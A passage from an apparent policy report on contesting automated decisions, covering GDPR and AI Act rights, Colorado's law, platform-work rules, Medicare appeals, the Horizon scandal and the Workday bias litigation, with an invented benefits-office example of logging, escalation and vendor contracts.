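| Platform Work Directive | Written reasons, review, and rectification or compensation | Two weeks for the reply | Platform work only |

Article 22(3) of the GDPR sets minimum safeguards, which since the SCHUFA ruling also apply to national laws that authorise automated decisions. It does not specify how a reviewer must handle a challenge. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that Article 22 remains in force in the EU, while the UK has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR.

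Article 22C of the UK version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), lists information about the decision as a separate safeguard. In the ICO's draft example of an automated loan decision, a person might need to know what data the lender processed, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified. The period would matter a great deal to a seasonal worker, whose earnings can look very different over three months than over twelve. The law firm Slaughter and May stresses that a deployer cannot meet the duty to provide this information by repeating its privacy notice.

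The UK articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The ICO describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*). The people affected therefore bear more of the burden of finding mistakes. The government can make regulations that add safeguards or set rules on how and when deployers must provide them.

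Article 86 of the AI Act covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. If a deployer bases a decision on output from one of these systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she is entitled to an explanation from the deployer. The deployer may need the vendor's help to give it. The right also applies to decisions in which a caseworker took a real part, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover.

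Article 86 gives only a right to an explanation. A claimant who learns that uneven deposits raised her score still has to find a right to reconsideration elsewhere, usually in benefits law. The article is outside the chapter on high-risk systems that the Digital Omnibus postponed, but it depends on that chapter's classification of systems, so relying on it before December 2027 would be unwise.

Colorado's statute applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Within 30 days of a decision against someone, the deployer must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language and explain the person's rights. If a benefits appeal also had to be filed within 30 days of the refusal, a notice sent on the last day would arrive too late to help.

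The person can correct false data, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". Under the October draft, she could still see her score. Crenshaw wanted deployers to disclose only the categories of data behind it, because people might use disclosed scores to work out a model's logic. One applicant's score reveals little about that logic, though an organised group could learn something from hundreds. Without the score, the applicant could not tell how far she was below the cut-off.

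Excluding scores from the right to correction is less harsh than it sounds when the model is fixed, because if the office changed a claimant's score from 86 to 30, the model would still return 86 next time. She needs a different decision, which she can request under the right to human review. Under the European guidelines of 2018, by contrast, the right to correct personal data covers scores as well as inputs. A prediction is not inaccurate under those guidelines merely because the predicted event never happens, but the person can add a statement to the record. This is useful if another official might later read the score without knowing how the dispute ended.

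The larger gap in Colorado is that a deployer owes review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If an employer rejects 4,900 of 5,000 applicants and each review takes 20 minutes, reviewing every rejection would take about 1,630 hours. If 10% of the rejected applicants ask for review, it would take about 163 hours. An employer that saved thousands of hours by using the tool would have difficulty calling 163 hours unreasonable. The August draft put the burden of proof on the deployer and listed factors such as the harm, its reversibility, the cost and the deployer's size. It presumed that review was reasonable where the outcome was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need.

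A person whom the deployer turns away cannot sue under the statute. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give the deployer 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed and was neither knowing nor repeated. Other laws still apply, including Colorado's anti-discrimination act, under which a court divides fault between the vendor and the deployer.

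Zweifel-Keegan explains that in California, a business must either let people opt out of automated decisions or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the result, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions tools. Opting out avoids the model's errors, but people have to do it before they know whether the model would get their case wrong.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives people who find work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers, the most detailed right of the five. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, so a platform could not lawfully repeat Uber's automatic deactivations. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks.

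If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must rectify it without delay and within two weeks of adopting it, or pay compensation if rectification is impossible. This deadline can pass before the platform has to answer a request for review. If a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and he asks for a review on 10 March, the reply is due by 24 March, but rectification was due by 15 March. A platform that waits for complaints before it checks suspensions will therefore often miss the rectification deadline.

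When a decision has infringed a worker's rights, the directive also requires the platform to take steps to avoid such decisions in future, including, "if appropriate", modifying the system or ceasing to use it. The same duty applies when the platform's own oversight finds a high risk of discrimination. A platform that licenses a closed model cannot modify it, but it can stop using it. It might also satisfy the duty with a class rule that exempts the affected workers from the model's decisions, since the aim is to prevent such decisions and changing the system is only one way to do that.

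Member states had until 2 December 2026 to transpose the directive into national law. A courier cannot normally enforce an untransposed directive against a private company, so in a country that missed the deadline, he has to rely on the GDPR and existing employment law, which national courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

US health insurance provides a large test of appeals as a safeguard. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide publicly funded cover mostly to people aged 65 and over, require advance approval (prior authorisation) for many treatments. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, reported in 2026 that the plans decided about 53 million such requests in 2024 and denied about 4.1 million in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the plans at least partly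 overturned 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered.

People appealed about 115 of every 1,000 denials, and 93 of those appeals succeeded while 22 failed. These proportions are close to those assumed for the invented benefits office.

The figures cover decisions made with and without automated tools, so they don't measure how well any particular model works. An appeal can also succeed because the doctor sent in a missing document, even if the first decision was made carefully. But if even a fifth of the 885 unappealed denials would have been overturned, that is about 177 denials, compared with the 93 that were overturned on appeal.

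The procedure is better than most because a plan that upholds its denial must forward the case to an independent reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask. This keeps patients who start an appeal from dropping out after the first refusal through exhaustion or confusion, but it doesn't help those who never appeal.

The same problem arises in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in 2023 over a tool called nH Predict. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing her with past patients. Patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care, and that it pressed its staff to keep to the estimates. UnitedHealth denies that it uses the tool to make coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to planning care. Humana faces a similar suit.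 Unlike UnitedHealth, it does not own the company behind the tool, so it is closer to the deployers discussed here.

The complaint alleges that the tool has an error rate of over 90%, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. These figures are consistent with almost any error rate across all denials. Of 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win 18. If all the other denials were right, the error rate would be 0.18%, and if they were all wrong, it would be 99.98%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true rate is probably below 90%, but measuring it would require checking a sample of the denials that patients did not appeal.

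In February 2025 the court dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. It allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed, because they depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff would make the decisions. The court also excused the plaintiffs from completing Medicare's appeal process before suing. It did not decide whether the tool is inaccurate or whether UnitedHealth let the tool override doctors.

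### People who never appeal

These numbers are a reason not to rely on appeals, which leave most errors in place, as they did in Michigan. People who appeal are also likely to be better informed, healthier or more confident than those who don't, so relying on appeals may leave the most vulnerable people worst off.

A successful appeal is also evidence about the system. The ICO's draft advises deployers to analyse review outcomes, because regular reversals may indicate a fault. In the invented office, 48 honest claimants appeal and about 38 win. About 19 of the winners have irregular earnings, though only a tenth of all claimants do. If the system treated everyone alike, about four would. A clerk who recorded each successful appellant's earnings pattern would notice the difference within a year.

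The office could then reopen the cases of people who never appealed. It flagged 252 irregular earners and has already paid 19 of them after they appealed. Reviewing the other 233 files at 20 minutes each would take about 78 hours. If assessors again wrongly refused 5% of the 221 honest claimants among them, they would clear about 210 more people, more than ten times the number who won on appeal.

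This reply works only if the affected group appeals often enough to be noticed. If irregular earners appealed half as often as other claimants, they would still account for about 10 of 29 successful appeals, enough to raise suspicion. If none of them appealed, perhaps because they work long shifts or do not read the language of the letter, the system would appear to treat them well. An office that relied only on appeals for evidence would then be most confident about its decisions on the people it was harming most. The office also needs a random sample of refusals that nobody contested.

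A deployer can also reconsider some decisions without waiting for a request. The UK's *Data Protection Act 2018* requires this in some law enforcement cases. An authority may withhold the usual information and the right to contest an automated decision where they would, for example, prejudice a criminal investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision itself as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The rule does not cover ordinary benefits decisions, but a benefits office could adopt the same practice for refusals that leave someone with no income.

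### One claimant's challenge

Suppose a hotel worker in an EU city works only in busy weeks and claims €250 for each week without work. The hotel pays her a week late, so some of her wages arrive in weeks she has claimed for. The fraud system gives her a score of 86, above the cut-off of 80, and the office stops her payments automatically.

**Day 0.** The office sends her a letter saying that an automated system flagged her claim, that the office suspects she worked in three weeks for which she claimed, and that she can object by phone, by post or online. The letter gives the dates of those weeks so that she knows which payslips to look for.

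On day 5, she objects and asks for her data. The office sends her its records of her deposits and the score. The records are accurate, so she has nothing to correct, and running the system again would produce the same score of 86.

On day 12, she sends payslips and the hotel's rota, which show that she earned each deposit in the week before it arrived. The office has asked the vendor which factors raised the score, but it does not need to wait for the answer because the dispute is about when she worked.

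On day 20, a caseworker who had no part in the refusal compares the payslips with her claims and finds that she did not work in any of the three weeks. The caseworker reverses the decision and writes to her to explain why. The office restarts her payments and pays €750 for the three payments it withheld. If it had resumed payments when she objected, she would have missed only one.

The office also deletes the fraud marker and tells any other agency that received it, as the GDPR generally requires. The score of 86 stays in the vendor's log, so the office adds a note to its own file that the deposits reflect late wages. The office records the reason for the reversal as irregular earnings, so the case will count towards the pattern.

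If the caseworker had upheld the refusal, she could have taken the same payslips to the benefits tribunal. If the office had neither answered within a month nor explained the delay, she could have complained to the data-protection authority.

Her next claim will probably get a high score too, because the hotel still pays late and the model has not changed. The office can send her future claims straight to an assessor so she does not have to prove the same thing every season.

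## Escalating a fault to the vendor and the regulator

When the caseworker paid the hotel worker, she recorded the reason as irregular earnings. One such entry is weak evidence of a fault in the model, because any system will sometimes flag an honest person, but a few weeks of entries can be strong evidence.

### How overrides reveal a pattern

In the invented office, irregular earners are 10% of claimants but account for 252 of the 600 flags, or 42%. If the system flagged everyone at the same rate, they would account for about 60. The office can see this disparity in its own records without access to the model, as long as it records every claimant's pay pattern.

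The imbalance shows up in less than two weeks. The office gets about 12 flags a week, and about eight of the first 20 concern irregular earners. If flags fell evenly across claimants, eight or more of the 20 would concern irregular earners only about four times in 10,000. An office that compared 50 characteristics of its claimants in this way would still have only about a 2% chance of a false alarm that large.

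A high flag rate among irregular earners does not by itself prove a fault, because they might commit more fraud. Overrides help to settle the question, but the office has to count them against the number of claimants, not just the number of flags. Suppose reviewers catch half of the wrong flags and never clear a fraudulent claim. They then override 120 flags on irregular earners and 120 on everyone else, which is 48% and 34% of the flags in each group. That gap looks modest because the reviewers miss half of the wrong flags, which actually make up 95% and 69% of each group's flags. The overrides come to 120 per 1,000 irregular earners and 13 per 1,000 other claimants, a ninefold difference.

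The vendor could still reply that the reviewers are too lenient with seasonal workers. A random check of honest claimants in both groups can rule that out, but the override log cannot.

An office that refuses every flagged claim and looks only at its 48 appeals has much less evidence. If four caseworkers share the appeals, each sees about five successful appeals a year from people with irregular earnings, often months apart, so each case looks like a one-off. If nobody records pay patterns, even counting all the appeals will not reveal the problem.

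### What to record

| Entry | Why it matters later |
|---|---|
| Model version and date | Shows whether the fault began with an update |
| Score, cut-off and any reasons on the screen | Shows what the reviewer was reacting to |
| Input data as sent | Lets the vendor run the same case again |
| Evidence the reviewer opened | Separates a real review from a quick confirmation |
| Decision, and a reason chosen from a short list | Lets the office count reasons, which free text does not |
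| Pay pattern and other basic facts about the claim | Lets the office compare groups |
| Later result, such as an appeal or audit | Shows whether the reviewer was right |

The office should make these entries for confirmed flags as well as overrides, and record the basic facts for claims the system never flagged, so that it has something to compare the overrides with. A list of reasons won't include "irregular earnings" until somebody has noticed the problem. Recording the pay pattern as a fact about every claim avoids this.

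Article 26(6) of the AI Act, as the European Commission reproduces it, will require deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only the logs they control. With a hosted system the vendor may hold the logs, so the office needs its own copy. Six months is also short for seasonal work, because an office that deleted its logs that soon could not compare one winter with the next. Colorado's statute requires deployers to keep the records needed to demonstrate compliance, such as version identifiers and changelogs, for at least three years.

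### From reviewer to regulator

The first step in the table below is a matter of good practice. The other three follow Article 26(5).

| Step | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer to responsible manager | The file contradicts the score for a reason that could recur | Send the case and the reason |
| Manager to vendor | Monitoring turns up something relevant to the system's performance | Send the pattern and sample cases |
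| Manager to vendor and regulator | Reason to consider that normal use may present a risk | Inform both without undue delay and suspend use |
| Manager to vendor, then regulator | A serious incident | Inform them immediately |

The manager needs the power to suspend the system, and everyone needs to know who that manager is. Perez describes a February 2026 accident at a station near Boston in which a man lay trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes while riders walked past a marked stop button that any of them could have pressed. Office staff may likewise fail to suspend a system if all of them share the power to do it.

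The manager can also be the obstacle, as the attorney's testimony about MiDAS suggests. Reviewers in the EU can bypass such a manager and report breaches of the AI Act directly to an authority, because the Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report them.

The third step depends on the word "risk", which the Act borrows from EU product-safety law. There it means a potential for harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable given the product's purpose and normal use. Article 26(5) sets a low standard of proof, since the deployer needs only "reason to consider" that use in line with the instructions "may" lead to such a risk. If a flag can stop someone's income, an office that knows how often its system wrongly flags honest people with irregular earnings would find it hard to deny that it has reason to consider the system a risk to fundamental rights.

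It is less clear whether the same pattern is a "serious incident". The definition, which Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces, includes serious harm to property and breaches of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights. A mistaken refusal may breach only national benefits law. It would more plausibly qualify if the office had breached the GDPR by automating the decision, or if most irregular earners were women or migrants and the pattern amounted to indirect discrimination.

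Banks have an easier version of the monitoring duty. They satisfy it by following the internal governance rules of EU financial services law.

### What the vendor must do with a report

Vendors must look for faults as well as wait for reports. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, a vendor must collect and analyse data on how its high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, this lets vendors learn from the system's use and correct it in time. Article 72 says only that deployers "may" provide such data. This leaves a gap, because only the vendor could combine the records of all its customers, and 40 small offices might each hold too few cases to see a pattern that is obvious in the total. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template for the monitoring plan, three months before the high-risk duties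 start for uses such as benefits.

The vendor's duties depend on how it classifies the fault. The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a vendor with reason to think its system breaches the Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately, and to inform deployers where applicable. The fraud system's vendor might answer that its model achieves the 94.4% accuracy stated in the instructions and so complies. Even then, a second paragraph applies if the vendor learns that the system presents a risk. The vendor must then immediately investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the risk, and inform the authorities. The joint investigation would let the office's staff tell the people who understand the model what they know about seasonal pay.

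The European Commission's *Article 73* sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The vendor must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach that harms people in several member states. A single fault in a fraud model sold across Europe could count as a widespread infringement. The vendor may send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline.

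After reporting, the vendor must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This matters for a hosted model because the vendor could otherwise replace the faulty version overnight and leave nobody able to reproduce the errors. The requirement is in tension with the duty to correct a non-compliant system immediately. The sensible way to satisfy both is to notify the authorities first and keep a working copy of the old version.

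If the deployer can't reach the vendor, the reporting duties pass to the deployer. The EU AI Act required the Commission to issue guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025, and the Commission published a draft on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, by the law firm Freshfields, a vendor that does not answer within 24 hours counts as unreachable. A benefits office might therefore have to investigate the causes of an incident in a model it cannot open. It could do little more than test the system from outside and hand over its records.

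### What the regulator can do

A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, can inspect material that the deployer cannot. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* lists access to a vendor's documentation, data sets and source code among the authority's powers, and states that complaints from individuals are expected to be an essential part of enforcement. The authority can use the office's log to decide where to look.

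The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the procedure. An authority with sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups. If the system does not comply, the authority must order the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of at most 15 working days. The company must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU, so a report from one city can help claimants in other countries. If the company does not act in time, the authority must restrict the system on its national market or remove it. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object.

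Fifteen working days is very little time to retrain, test and reassess a model. A vendor facing that deadline may well withdraw the system instead, and its customers would have to manage without it.

According to Springlex's *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk*, the authority must require measures against a high-risk system that endangers fundamental rights, even if the system complies with the Act. The vendor's 94.4% figure therefore does not rule out such measures.

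Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 79*), but the vendor's duty to correct systems like the fraud score starts only on 2 December 2027 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 20*). Until then, an authority has few high-risk requirements to enforce against such a system. An office that finds a fault today has to rely mainly on its contract, though it can also report a data-protection problem to the data-protection authority.

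### Suspension and what weakens it

Suspending the system is the strongest override a deployer has, because it stops all future outputs. Article 26(5) requires suspension when normal use may present a risk, and has no exception for deployers that have no other way to do the work.

Suppose the invented office suspends its fraud score for two months. Reading every claim instead, at 20 minutes each, would take about 3,300 hours a year, or nearly two people's full-time work. If the office can spare only the 200 hours a year it now spends on flags, it can check 600 random claims a year. Those would include about 12 frauds, compared with 120 among the flagged claims. Over two months, the office would lose the chance to catch about 18 frauds, and about 80 honest people would avoid being wrongly flagged. Many councils would accept that trade-off, but a manager who has never calculated it will probably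 consider only the missed fraud.

A partial suspension would be less disruptive. The office could stop using the score for irregular earners and keep it for everyone else, which is the class rule from the earlier example. This may not satisfy Article 26(5), which requires the deployer to suspend "the use of that system". The office could argue that the risk comes from only one kind of use and ends when that use stops. It would be safer for the office to raise this argument with the authority when reporting the risk than to assume the authority agrees.

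The manual fallback has to exist before the office needs it. Staff who have only ever checked flags may not know how to choose claims for investigation, and the old forms and guidance may be gone. The office needs a fallback even if it never finds a fault, because somebody else can stop the system. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its newest models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had released one of them to the public three days earlier, and restored that model worldwide only on 1 July. A benefits office whose vendor had built on that model would have lost its system for nearly three weeks through no fault of its own.

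The difficulty of replacing a vendor also makes suspension less effective, though more slowly. Replacement usually requires a new tender, new training and the transfer of years of records, so both the office and the vendor know that the office will probably return to the same product. Dependence is worst when one company supplies the score, the case files and the payment software, since stopping the score may disable the others. An office can reduce this risk by buying the score as a separate component, with a payment route that works without it.

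The office should also decide in advance what would end a suspension. It might require a new version number, acceptable results on its own set of old claims, and a signed decision from the manager. Anthropic's models came back in stages after the company trained a filter against the weakness that prompted the order.

### Contract terms that give a deployer leverage

A vendor that faces no deadline can leave a fault unrepaired for a long time. In the invented office, every 90 days of delay means about 59 more wrong flags on irregular earners. These are terms the office could ask for before it signs:

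| Term | What to ask for | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Response times | An answer in one working day, a reproduced fault in five, a workaround in ten | Retraining may take months |
| Notice of updates | Warning 30 days ahead, with the groups whose scores will change | Urgent security fixes cannot wait |
| Version freeze | The right to stay on a tested version for a fixed period | It also preserves the old version's faults |
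| Audit | Group error rates, test access, and an independent auditor | Someone has to pay the auditor |
| Exit | Termination without penalty for an unrepaired fault, and export of all records | It helps only if another supplier or a manual process exists |

Public buyers in the EU can base part of their contracts on model clauses for AI, published by a group of procurement specialists working with the European Commission and updated in March 2025. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Under the full version, a supplier that has reason to think its system breaches the clauses must correct it immediately, including when a comment from the customer prompted the concern. The supplier must also help the customer explain individual outputs and submit to audits. The clauses are voluntary, and they leave payment, delivery times, liability and governing law to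 the main contract. A buyer that relies on them alone therefore has no deadline for a repair and no agreed compensation.

US federal guidance deals more with how to leave a vendor or stop using a system. In memorandum M-25-22 of April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to avoid dependence on a vendor through contract terms on data and model portability, knowledge transfer and clear pricing. It also calls for vendors to give notice before they add new AI features to a service. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to safely stop using a high-impact system if it does not meet minimum practices, which include monitoring, human oversight and a route of appeal. In December 2025 the Office added M-26-04, under which suppliers of large language models must offer users a way to report outputs that breach its principles on truthfulness and ideological neutrality.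 This reporting channel is narrow and would not normally cover a wrong fraud score. The memoranda bind federal agencies but not cities or private employers, though either can copy their terms.

The contract should include a separate clause requiring the vendor to produce test results for customers, apart from any tests it runs for its lawyers. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* advises employers to ask vendors how they test for bias and to obtain contractual assurances about it. A buyer that waits for a lawsuit may not get the results. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (2026) that a magistrate judge refused in May to make the software company Workday hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and legal privilege protected it.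 The Colorado Department of Law asked in its August notice whether vendors should have to disclose their testing, or disclose that they had done none. A buyer can already ask vendors the same question in a tender.

### Horizon

The British Post Office had a contract, a helpline and a large vendor with expert staff, but it still failed to act on faults in Horizon, its accounting software, for well over a decade. Fujitsu supplied Horizon, which the Post Office introduced in 1999 and which recorded transactions in thousands of local branches. Horizon was not a predictive model, but the branches were in much the same position as the people in the invented office. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally held the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, liable for it. Subpostmasters could not inspect the system or record in it that they disputed a figure. Between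 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data.

A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could produce errors. The organisation nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The report could not rule out that the affair had contributed to 13 suicides. Paul Patterson, Fujitsu's head in Europe, told the inquiry in January 2024 that people at the company had known about bugs from the start.

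People in both organisations therefore knew of the faults, but the organisations failed in how they handled that knowledge. Many subpostmasters testified that the helpline had told them nobody else was having the problem. Each case looked like isolated carelessness or theft, just as each successful appeal in the benefits office can look like a one-off. People outside the Post Office eventually connected the cases. In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters, others came forward, and 555 claimants eventually sued together. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls.

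The Post Office also had a reason not to look for faults, because it brought many of the prosecutions itself and a bug report could undermine its own convictions. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised it that Fujitsu's expert witness had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office then sensibly set up regular calls to pool reports of Horizon problems, but Clarke soon learned of an instruction to shred the minutes. This is a good reason for the benefits office to give an internal auditor a copy of the override records, so that people embarrassed by them can't destroy the only copy, and to have someone outside the fraud team decide when to report a fault.

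### Who answers for the error

An escalation record also affects who pays. Colorado's statute lets a person sue both vendor and deployer under the state's anti-discrimination laws and has the court divide fault between them. The vendor is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the vendor intended, documented or contracted for, and only if the output materially influenced the decision. Suppose an employer reports that a hiring tool rejects older applicants, the vendor does nothing for six months, and the employer keeps using the tool. The report increases the vendor's share of the fault, but it also proves that the employer knew. The report helps the employer much more if the employer stopped relying on the tool at the same time.

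Vendors often try to avoid such arguments with an indemnity, a promise by the customer to cover the vendor's losses. From January 2027, Colorado law will void contract terms that shield either party from damages for its own part in unlawful discrimination. If a court awards a job applicant $100,000 and puts 60% of the fault on the vendor, the vendor cannot use its standard terms to pass its $60,000 share to the employer. The ban does not protect an employer that used the tool in a way the vendor never intended, if the vendor had met its disclosure duties. Either side may still buy insurance. These rules cover only discrimination, so they do not apply to a refusal that is wrong but not discriminatory.

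*Mobley v. Workday* will show how far existing US law reaches a vendor. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and that the software discriminated against him by race, age and disability. He sued Workday, not the employers. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the case continue in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). As Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains, she accepted that Workday could be its customers' "agent" because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates.

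Under that reasoning, the vendor's liability depends on the quality of human review. An employer whose recruiters never see the rejected candidates has delegated far more than one whose recruiters study every application. Poor oversight may therefore expose both the vendor and the employer to liability, which gives vendors a reason to care how customers use their products.

The case has grown since. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a nationwide group claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In March 2026 Lin held that the federal age-discrimination law covers job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported, and in July she refused Workday an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. In June she allowed claims under California law by people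 who live and applied for jobs elsewhere. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, attribute this to the allegation that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. A disability claim also survived, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). It alleges that the software screens people out by indirect signs of illness, such as gaps in employment history. Workday denies the claims and says its tools do not make hiring decisions.

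On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people, since each customer decides whether to switch the features on. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not.

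The comparison is weak evidence of bias. Most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, and the people who join such a lawsuit are mostly people whom employers turned down, so both sets of employers would produce the same accounts whether or not the tool was biased. The point about missing evidence is stronger, because an applicant cannot tell whether software scored her. Someone with a log of the feature, version and score for each application could check in minutes. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

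The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, notes that member states must transpose it by 9 December 2026, and that it introduces both duties to disclose evidence and presumptions that can help a claimant when technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove. Bauer runs a compliance firm, but these points come from the directive itself. The presumptions would help a person facing a closed model. A vendor that controls updates can also be liable for defects that appear after the sale. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so a claimant could not use it to recover the €750 the office withheld. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make other claims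 easier to prove, but dropped it from its work programme in February 2025.

A claimant who wants compensation for more than the missed payments will usually have to use national law or Article 82 of the GDPR, which covers financial loss and distress caused by a breach of data-protection rules. She can claim from the office, which decided to process her data. A vendor that hosts the model for the office is liable only if it broke its own duties under the GDPR or departed from the office's instructions, and a vendor that merely licenses a copy may not be processing her data. A vendor that supplied a bad model but ran it as agreed could therefore owe her nothing under Article 82, and the office would bear the cost unless its contract lets it recover the money.
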